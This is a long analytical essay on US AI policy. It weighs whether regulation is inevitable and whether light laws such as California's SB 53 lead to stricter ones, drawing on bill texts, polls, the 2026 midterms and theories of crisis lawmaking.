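# Is AI regulation inevitable, and do light early rules lead to harsher ones?

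## What the argument claims and how United States AI law is made

In the United States, legislators, companies and advocacy groups disagree about whether government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and how strictly. People on several sides of the dispute argue that some regulation will come whatever its opponents do, so the practical question is what kind. Those who accept this argument still disagree about what a moderate first law would do. Some expect it to satisfy the public demand for rules and set a limit on them, while others expect it to lead to stricter ones.

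Much of this debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which lawmakers usually define by the computing power used to train them. A frontier AI law puts duties on the developers of these models rather than regulating particular uses of AI, such as hiring or therapy. A light-touch law mainly requires disclosure and reporting, carries modest penalties, and lets companies release models without government approval.

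State legislators deciding how to vote on a light-touch AI bill need to forecast what it will lead to. If light laws tend to grow stricter, a member who wants strict rules has a reason to vote for the bill instead of holding out for more, while a member who wants no rules has a reason to vote against it instead of accepting it in the hope of preventing something worse.

Companies face the same choice. In August 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to California's governor about a state bill called SB 1047. He said the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this, according to Waters (2024), in *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*. A year later Anthropic endorsed a lighter California bill, SB 53, while saying that it would prefer a federal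 law. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53, according to Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*.

### Four claims

The argument contains four separate claims.

- The inevitability claim: some AI regulation will come regardless of efforts to stop it.
- The delay claim: refusing moderate rules now makes the eventual rules harsher or worse designed.
- The first-step claim: a light first law makes stricter later laws more likely.
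- The ceiling claim: a light first law makes stricter later laws less likely.

Speakers often combine the inevitability claim, that some governance is coming, with the delay claim, that later governance will be worse. Anthropic did this in its letter supporting SB 53, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It described the choice as developing AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Anthropic had already warned in *The case for targeted regulation*, published after SB 1047 failed, that waiting could end in "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". That warning was mainly about badly designed rules that hold back progress and still fail to prevent the risks.

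The inevitability claim can be true while the other three are false. This would be the case if legislatures regulated AI only after accidents, and the size of the accident alone determined how strict the law was. Regulation would certainly come, but passing or rejecting a moderate bill would not change the content of the eventual law. The delay claim, however, depends on something like the inevitability claim. If opponents could block all regulation permanently, there would be no eventual rules for their refusal to make worse.

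The delay claim and the first-step claim can both be true of the same bill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the bill passes, there is an 80% chance that the legislature tightens it somewhat within ten years. If it fails, there is a 30% chance of a severe law in that time, after a disaster, and a 70% chance of no law. Passing the bill then makes a stricter later law more likely (80% against 30%), as the first-step claim holds. Rejecting it makes any later law far harsher, as the delay claim holds. An opponent of regulation could reasonably support or oppose the bill, depending on how he weighs a probable small burden against a less likely large one.

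The first-step and ceiling claims contradict each other only when they concern the same law over the same period. A reporting law might reduce pressure on a legislature to act for three years, and then in the eighth year its accumulated reports might be used to argue for a stricter law. Two light laws can also have different effects if only one of them bars further rules.

### State law, federal law and preemption

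Congress makes law for the whole country, and each state legislature makes law for its own state. At either level, a bill that passes goes to the president or the governor, who can sign or veto it. Tran noted that as of October 2025 no comprehensive federal law governed AI development, so the states had moved first. California matters most among them because so many of the leading developers have their headquarters there. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, named California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best placed to bind frontier developers.

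Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. This power rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (2023), a legal primer from the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes two kinds. Congress can write into a statute that it overrides state law, or a court may find that the statute does so by implication. According to a Duke University guide (2022), courts usually find implied preemption when Congress meant to regulate the entire field, or when the state rule would undermine the federal goal even though a company could obey both. Congress can also protect state law with a "savings clause" that names what the statute does not preempt.

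Federal agencies can displace state law only under authority that Congress has given them, as Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) explains. An executive order can do so only if it is itself valid. A president who wants to override a state's AI law therefore needs a legal basis in a statute or in the president's own constitutional powers.

When Congress sets a standard, it can make it a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because it displaces weaker state pollution standards but permits stronger ones. Buzbee (2009) found that floors are common in federal regulation and ceilings far less so. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argued that the two have fundamentally different effects on institutions. Under a floor, several lawmakers stay active and any state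 can try something stricter, whereas under a ceiling, a supporter of stricter rules has to persuade the federal government.

*Null Preemption* (2010) points out that both arrangements depend on a federal standard. Congress could instead forbid state rules without replacing them. A ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, proposed and dropped in 2025, would have done roughly that.

"Ceiling" also has a political sense, which the ceiling claim uses: a first law that stricter proposals fail to get past, though no law forbids them. A light federal law that also barred state rules would make the claim true for the states by legal force, whatever their voters wanted, and only a federal change could lift the limit. If the federal law set only a light floor, politics would decide whether stricter state rules followed.

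### What makes a law strict

Judging whether a later law is stricter than an earlier one requires comparing whom each covers, what they must do, who checks compliance, whether anyone can block a release, and what penalties and liability follow. Two California bills, both by State Senator Scott Wiener, serve as reference points. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025. The table is based on the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). In the table, an "operation" is a single arithmetic step during training.

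| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and versions that a developer had fine-tuned (trained further) at large scale | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Duties | Before training: cybersecurity and a written safety protocol. Before release: risk assessment and safeguards. No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Incident reports within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
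| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training begins | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General; a new Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
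| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the Attorney General could sue for damages, punitive damages and court orders | No new duty of care and no new damages claim for harm from a model; existing law still applies |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both focus on disasters. SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

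SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in who sets the safety standard. Under SB 1047, the state would have set it by requiring developers to take reasonable care and prohibiting them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own framework, and the state holds it to what it wrote. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic had pointed out in *The case for targeted regulation* that if rules required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices.

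Even so, SB 1047 would not have required official approval before a model's release, as a licensing law would. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, an auditor would have checked their compliance once a year, and the Attorney General could have sued. Regulation could therefore go well beyond SB 1047. A later law could also be much stricter than SB 53 and still be milder than SB 1047.

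Penalties show why a single score for stringency can mislead. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation comes to $10 million, ten times SB 53's cap. For a model that cost $1 billion, it comes to $100 million. But SB 1047's penalties applied only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's smaller fine covers a wider range of violations, including a late report or a missing document. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, business groups objected to this, calling a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. SB 53 is still clearly the lighter law overall, and the committee itself called it "very light-touch".

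Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter, with independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. The committee's analysis lists removing the audits and changing both figures among the amendments that answered opponents' concerns. The shutdown requirement had already failed with SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

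The two texts also differ in how their coverage could be changed. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology only recommends new definitions of who is covered, each year from 2027, and changing them takes a vote of the legislature. The legislature also found in SB 53 that more legislation may be needed if smaller developers' models become dangerous. The law bars California's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

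### What would count as evidence

When a stricter law follows a light one, the light one may not have caused it. Rising public concern could have produced both, with the light law passing while concern was moderate and the stricter one after concern had grown. This common-cause problem affects almost every example people offer for the first-step claim.

Amodei's change of position partly fits the first-step claim that a light law leads to demands for a strict one. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) recalls that Anthropic backed transparency laws, including SB 53, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. It now calls for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release, which goes further than SB 1047 did. Amodei had expected the evidence gained through transparency to inform later legislation, which fits the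 claim. But his leading example of what changed is the discovery that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, and others like it posed serious cybersecurity risks. He does not trace that discovery to a transparency law, and a discovery of that kind would have strengthened the case for binding rules even without SB 53.

The ceiling claim has the same problem. If California passes nothing stricter for years, the reason may be that SB 53 satisfied the demand for regulation. Or the industry opposition that got the audits out of SB 53 may have remained strong enough to keep them out of every later bill, in which case SB 53 was not what prevented stricter rules.

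Separating these explanations requires comparing places that faced the same events and the same level of public concern but differed in whether they had a light law. Suppose five of ten states with a light law later pass a strict one. If two of ten similar states without a light law also pass a strict one, that supports the first-step claim. If eight do, that supports the ceiling claim. If five do, the light laws probably made no difference, and concern or events drove the result. Testing the delay claim requires comparing the content of the rules eventually adopted in places that had refused a moderate bill with those in places that had accepted one.

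Real states will not fit this design neatly. Legislatures pass light laws where concern is already high, so the states with such laws were more likely to pass strict ones from the start. States also copy one another. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected SB 53 to help supporters of a similar New York bill, who could now argue that New York should at least match California. One state's law may therefore affect states that have none, which makes the comparison less clear. The number of cases is also small, and a federal law could change the position of every state at once.

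Light bills that nearly passed offer a partial solution. If one failed for a reason unrelated to public concern, such as a crowded legislative calendar, that state makes a fairer comparison with one where a similar bill passed. The legislative record can also help show whether a light law contributed to a stricter bill. It did if the strict bill's sponsors rely on incident reports that the light law produced, or build on its definitions. It probably did not if they cite only a widely known accident. Evidence for the ceiling claim would be legislators who give the existing law as their reason for voting against a stricter one, and who had not opposed stricter bills before that law passed.

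## Will some AI regulation come whatever its opponents do?

Some AI regulation has already come, if any law anywhere in the United States counts. California has had SB 53 since September 2025, and National Law Review predicts that the AI laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the baseline that companies must meet.

A binding federal law on frontier developers is less certain than AI regulation of some kind, and a strict one, such as a law requiring government approval before a model's release, is even less certain. State laws do not oblige Congress to act, though arguments for inevitability often infer federal regulation from them.

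### Who makes the claim

In June 2026, after President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, the AI policy newsletter Transformer argued that "you can't not regulate AI". Its article, *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, reasoned that models would eventually become powerful enough to threaten national security, and that any government would then respond, whatever its ideology. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Sixteen months later, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, he set up a scheme under which companies share new frontier models with the government for testing. If a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, the government gets exclusive access to it for up to 30 days.

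The order is good evidence that capable models can lead even an administration hostile to regulation to act. It is weaker evidence that a binding law will follow, because the scheme is voluntary and the administration softened it before signing. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a leaked earlier draft had given the government 90 days of advance access.

Several former opponents of AI regulation now support some form of it. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Transformer noted in June that the main pro-industry super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) had begun to endorse regulation, and that Senator Ted Cruz, long dismissive of AI risks, was urging Congress to address catastrophic ones. A company can ask for a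 national law because it expects one, wants to shape it, or prefers a single set of rules to fifty sets of state rules, so this support does not amount to a prediction that a law will pass.

The boldest forecast of a strict law came the day after the November 2026 midterm elections. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that would set tough safety standards and require the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He called this likely but not guaranteed.

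### The pressures behind it

People who think some AI regulation is inevitable point to visible harms, state laws, companies' wish for certainty and public demand. Harms have drawn Congress's attention. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to them within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review. But Congress can request reports from an industry and investigate it for years without regulating it.

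States add to the pressure for regulation because one large state's law can govern products sold everywhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most such laws, counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills over the last two state legislative sessions and warned that a single state's law could become de facto federal regulation. More bills may follow the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

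A patchwork of state laws gives companies a reason to want a federal one. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) explains that even the Leading the Future network, the industry's main electoral group, believes a single federal law should preempt the states. But the network wants a law that removes other laws. National Law Review judges preemption far less likely now that Democrats control Congress, since their proposals generally treat federal rules as a floor. A floor would leave companies subject to both state and federal laws, so companies that wanted a federal law for certainty may oppose a bill that doesn't provide it.

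### What the public wants, and how much it cares

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. In that survey, 65% answered too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. When the center repeated the question in June and July, 68% answered too little, a change that was not statistically significant according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of both parties chose "too little" in the second survey, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. In the first survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive also said the government had done too little, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

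Other surveys also found majority support for AI regulation. National Law Review cites an October poll in which 66% of registered voters wanted more of it. In 2025 the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about specific proposals before Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still backed all five domestic proposals. This was a harder test of support than Annenberg's, because respondents had to weigh an objection.

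Someone who wants to protect children from chatbots and someone who wants the government to license frontier models can both answer "too little", so these answers don't show which laws people want Congress to pass. Annenberg's question also doesn't name a level of government. When the center asked in the spring who should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. People may also want rules without trusting the government to write them. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

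The larger weakness is that few people base their vote on AI. In an October *New York Times*/Siena poll that asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. Days before the vote, Hashim, Irwin and Ford drew on both polls in *Was this the AI election?* (2026) and concluded that AI was not the primary issue in the campaigns. Cato cites a Gallup poll in which voters ranked AI and data centers tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

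In NBC's exit polls, by contrast, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage, citing Politico. Cato reports 57% in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi on the same measure. These figures and the earlier ones can both be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. In several of the NBC polls, AI still came last, behind issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

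The exit polls probably overstate the pressure to legislate, and the single-issue polls probably understate it. An issue that ranks tenth can still produce a law if almost nobody opposes it or if a small group cares intensely. But a member of Congress who does nothing about a low-priority issue will rarely lose a seat over it.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers. Early estimates gave them as many as 261 House seats. Lau and colleagues report that the count on 1 December was at least 259 to 173, with three of the 435 seats not yet included. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44.

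Commentators disagree about whether AI helped them win. Hashim wrote after the results that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. The campaigns seem to have thought the subject helped them. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Technology and AI ranked sixth among Democratic advertising topics by spending, just ahead of crime.

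Much of this anger was about data centers. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, about half of which were in Ohio. Some measures banned data centers, while others only changed zoning or required approval for new sites. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to a data center in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share wanting more regulation barely changed. Someone angry about an electricity bill may welcome a moratorium on construction but not care whether frontier models are independently audited. The election is therefore stronger evidence that Congress will do something about AI than that it will regulate frontier developers.

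### What industry money achieved

The industry's electoral strategy was to make supporting regulation politically risky for candidates. Leading the Future copied this strategy from a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Leading the Future's backers included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, a rival network that favors AI safety rules.

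By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million. Gage attributes $27.9 million of it to the industry's side and $44.4 million to groups that favor regulation, so the opponents of regulation did not even have the larger budget. (Their donors spent far more on Republicans generally. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*.)

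The industry's clearest success came when Alex Bores, a former New York legislator who wanted stricter AI rules, lost a House primary after heavy spending against him. But in June, after 35 elections, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies were getting very little for their money. In the general election, the Leading the Future network entered three competitive races and lost them all. The largest was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. An allied committee spent a reported $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who had campaigned on technology policy.

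Candidates' party probably mattered more to the results than their position on AI, since Republicans lost with safety money behind them as well as with industry money. Public First's Democratic candidates won, and its Republican candidates mostly lost. All 11 candidates targeted by two other pro-regulation groups were defeated, but most of them were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national wave. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results a "crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Public First had an obvious interest in that reading.

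The test was also small. The two biggest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future finished the cycle with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. The elections show that the industry's money could not protect its candidates in a bad year for Republicans, but not how well it would work in an ordinary year or how well lobbying will work on a Congress already in office.

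Members of Congress may still draw the stronger conclusion. Hashim expects them to fear the industry's super PACs less. If they do, the election results will have made regulation more likely, even though AI money decided few races.

### Social media as a counterexample

Every pressure described so far has existed before without producing a federal law. In 2018 the public learned that Facebook had let the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvest the personal data of up to 87 million users. Mark Zuckerberg and other chief executives testified at congressional hearings. Haven (2026) points out in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* that eight years later the United States still has no federal data privacy law that deals with what happened. California passed its own privacy law in 2018, so the weakest form of the inevitability claim was true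 of social media, but the claim that federal regulation is inevitable was not.

Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, blames both parties for giving way to the industry's money and access, and to its warnings that regulation would damage the economy and national security. She saw Congress repeat the pattern with AI. After the release of ChatGPT, Senate leaders convened AI Insight Forums in 2023, and Haven spoke at one. In 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer published a roadmap that advised committees to consider various concerns about AI, but no legislation followed.

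AI differs from social media in at least two ways that make social media a poor guide here. Frontier models pose direct security problems for the government, which is why an administration opposed to regulation eventually arranged to test them. And this time some of the largest companies are asking for mandatory rules and paying to elect candidates who support such rules. Haven sees a further difference in public opposition to AI, whose range and scale she considers unprecedented.

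Despite these differences, the comparison still shows that Congress can postpone acting when concern is widespread but there is no deadline. Companies that endorse regulation in general can still oppose each particular bill, and Haven expects the industry to present weak rules to the new majority as a reasonable compromise. The comparison seriously weakens the idea that public demand and a scandal are enough to bring regulation. It weakens Transformer's argument much less, because that argument depends on what the models can do.

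### Sixty votes and a signature

A federal bill needs a majority in each chamber and then the president's signature. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and force a vote. Using this rule to block a bill is called a filibuster. With 56 seats, Democrats need four Republican votes if all their own senators vote together.

If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators, rather than four, and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump's attitude therefore matters a great deal until his term ends in January 2029.

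Trump's record on the 2026 executive order supports both sides. He was due to sign it on 21 May but pulled out that day after conversations with Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Within weeks he signed a softened version. He will evidently accept some government involvement when security officials press for it, but he has not yet accepted a requirement that companies could not decline.

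Hashim suggests that Trump might compromise because he hates losing, may replace the advisers who steered him before the midterms, and may face less fierce lobbying from companies that now have to deal with a Democratic Congress. National Law Review agrees that a poor Republican result could open the way to compromise. It adds that Congress could attach AI provisions to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization or a spending bill, so that Trump couldn't veto them without vetoing the whole bill.

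Democrats must first agree among themselves. A party insider quoted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) said, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." The paper describes progressives around Senator Bernie Sanders who want data center moratoriums, worker protections and new taxes, and business-friendly members who want milder versions of these. Other Democrats would start with the disclosure rules that California and New York already have. Another group has taken up the demands of AI safety organizations, such as independent audits and limits on chip exports. Many newly elected members have no settled position.

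Democrats are also competing over who will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, due to become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Meanwhile, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan frontier bill, in a stricter form that her Republican co-author had not accepted. A stricter bill may unite more Democrats, but it makes it harder to win the four Republican senators they need. Senate rules and the veto therefore push toward a light federal law, even though the election favored supporters of strict ones.

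### Forecasts with dates

Those who doubt that Congress will pass AI legislation have the better record so far. In September 2025, Bloomberg thought a comprehensive federal AI law was unlikely to pass that year (Hashim, *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*), and none did. In June 2026, Hashim expected Washington's dysfunction to stop GAAIA, a federal bill, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*).

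Hashim's forecast of 4 November, that a strict bill will pass in early 2027, therefore reverses his view of five months before. The change is reasonable, since control of Congress was about to change hands and the Democrats no longer had an electoral reason for delay. Others expected much less from the same results. National Law Review says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and that children's online safety and chip export controls have the best chance. It expects no comprehensive legislation unless there is a major AI incident. Cato also thinks federal legislation will probably stall, which it says could bring a wave of state laws.

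None of these forecasters gives a probability, but Hashim's prediction is specific enough to be proven wrong. If Congress has not passed a bill with mandatory testing and approval by the summer of 2027, he will have been wrong at least about the timing. The general claim that federal regulation is inevitable has no deadline, so a supporter can answer every failed bill by saying that the law is still coming. That may well prove true eventually, but it is little help to a legislator deciding whether to accept a moderate bill this year.

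### Control without a law

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that the federal government already regulates AI. In a March 2026 column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*, he described this regulation as "off the books." The leading companies keep national security officials informed of their progress. If those officials saw something alarming, they would tell the president and Congress, and formal restrictions would probably follow. The threat of those restrictions leads the companies to try to show that their products are reasonably safe.

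Marcus disputes this description in *A sad day for America*, a response to an earlier Trump order against state AI laws. He held that the order essentially left AI unregulated in America, because federal law on the subject barely exists. The disagreement is largely about the word "regulation", which Marcus uses for duties that a court can enforce and Cowen uses for pressure that changes what companies do. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, is closer to Cowen on the facts. It describes the government as already a major actor in AI, through funding, procurement, regulation and military use, and fears that "cooperation" on security will become industrial policy.

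If informal control counts as regulation, the inevitability claim is true at the federal level too, but only in a weak sense. Officials can relax informal pressure without a vote, the public cannot see what officials have asked for, and companies have no clear standard to meet or to challenge in court. Informal control could even delay a statute by giving Congress a reason to think that someone is already overseeing AI.

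Cowen himself thinks informal control cannot last. He expects that at some point a person or institution will demand a formal answer about what the rules allow, and that Congress will then pay more attention. He took the public dispute between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a step in that direction. Some in the industry fear instead that informal control could itself turn into formal control. According to Lawfare, Sacks reportedly told Trump in May that he worried a "voluntary" review of models could become a licensing regime in all but name.

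### Inevitability as a way of winning support

People who call a law inevitable usually want it. Opponents who believe them have a reason to stop fighting and start negotiating over details, which makes the law more likely. This is a good reason to discount such claims from advocates. Anthropic, for example, made the claim while endorsing SB 53. Transformer has disclosed that its publisher receives funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

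Someone with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and the objection doesn't weaken the evidence from polls, state laws or seat counts. It matters most for strict federal law, where the evidence is thinnest. It also applies to claims of inevitability made after the event. Transformer called Trump's order inevitable the day after he signed it, less than two weeks after he had refused to sign a stronger one.

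Believing the claim does not commit anyone to compromise either. In *A deal not worth making*, Hashim argued that supporters of safety rules were in a strong bargaining position and need not concede much, because voters are worried and want AI regulated. He advised them to offer only narrow preemption in exchange for a federal frontier law, and otherwise to keep fighting. Opponents of regulation who accept that a law is coming may also refuse to compromise, unless they accept the delay claim too.

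## Does delay make the eventual rules harsher?

If delay makes the eventual rules harsher, people who dislike regulation have a self-interested reason to accept a moderate law now. Anthropic made this argument in October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and urged governments to act within eighteen months.

Most of its evidence was about the speed of progress. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, scores had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. In 2023 the company had warned that models might pose real risks within two or three years, through cyberattacks or help with biological and other weapons. It now thought those risks were substantially closer.

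Anthropic did not explain at any length why a slow response would lead to the "knee-jerk regulation" it warned of. The argument needs three premises:

- A serious incident is likely.
- Legislatures act hastily after a serious incident.
- A law already in place softens their response.

Rapid progress makes an incident more likely, but it has no bearing on how legislatures behave.

Anthropic hinted at how an existing law might soften the response. It offered its own safety policy as a prototype for regulation. Under the policy's "if-then" structure, stronger safeguards become compulsory once tests show that a model has crossed a set threshold. If a law worked the same way, an alarming test result would trigger measures that legislators had calmly agreed on beforehand. A pure transparency law such as SB 53 has no such trigger, so it could soften the response only by giving legislators better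 information or letting them point to something they had already done.

### Lawmaking after a crisis

The main theories of crisis lawmaking come from outside technology policy. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs studied how wars and depressions enlarged American government. He described a "ratchet effect," in which the public demands action during a crisis, the government takes new powers, and afterwards it gives up only some of them. The rest survive because new agencies and legal precedents outlast the emergency and people get used to the new powers. Higgs did not think that every crisis had this effect. During the depression of the 1890s the government took few new powers, largely because its leaders believed that it shouldn't.

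In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called them focusing events, meaning sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. A focusing event pushes a problem up the political agenda, but a new law is much more likely if an organized group already has a proposal to offer. Scientists and engineers pressed for new policy after earthquakes. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and there was less debate about policy.

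The legal scholar Roberta Romano's work on financial scandals is the closest match to Anthropic's warning. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed and weeks after the telephone company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano argued that several of the Act's main corporate governance rules had little support in the research available at the time. Reformers had promoted those rules for years, and the scandals gave them the chance to get the rules passed. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she proposed that financial laws passed after a crisis should expire unless Congress reviews and renews them, because legislatures rarely repeal such laws.

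Higgs, Birkland and Romano all give some support to the premise that legislatures act hastily, though Birkland's cases show that a disaster can also lead to little new law. None of them shows that an earlier law softens the response, and Sarbanes-Oxley is evidence that it doesn't. If Romano is right, Congress overreacted even though federal law had required public companies to disclose their finances since the 1930s, much as a light-touch AI law requires developers to disclose their safety practices.

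An earlier law can make a harsh response easier, because officials in a hurry use whatever powers they already have. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law about trading with wartime enemies.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict AI law is ten years from now. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the legislature passes nothing today, there is a 40% chance of a serious incident, after which it passes a law at 8. If no incident happens, it eventually passes a very mild law, at 1. The average strictness is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1, or 3.8. The table compares this with a light law, at 2, passed today.

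| | Chance of an incident | Strictness after an incident | Strictness without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law now | 40% | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Light law that prevents some incidents and softens the response | 35% | 6 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Light law that only softens the response | 40% | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Light law that only prevents some incidents | 35% | 8 | 2 | 4.1 |
| Light law that does neither | 40% | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |

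A light law that changes neither the chance of an incident nor the response raises the average, because it adds a burden in the years when nothing goes wrong. The delay claim therefore depends on the law softening the response or preventing incidents. With these figures, a law that prevented incidents without softening the response would need to cut their chance from 40% to below 30% to bring the average under 3.8. A disclosure law with modest penalties may not achieve that.

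Whether the light law helps also depends on how likely an incident is. If the law only softens the response to an incident, from 8 to 6, it lowers the average only when the chance of an incident is above one in three. Someone who thinks an incident is less likely than that can accept the rest of the argument and still do better by refusing the law.

The light law might also grow stricter without any incident, as the first-step claim predicts. If it went from 2 to 3, the average for the most favorable light law in the table would rise from 3.4 to 4.05, which is worse for an opponent of regulation than having no law now.

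A company may care about the worst outcome as well as the average. A developer that could survive a law at 6 but not one at 8 might accept a higher average to avoid the 8. The scale also doesn't measure how well the rules are designed, which was Anthropic's main worry in 2024, so a hasty law could be mild and still be useless.

### The Fable 5 order

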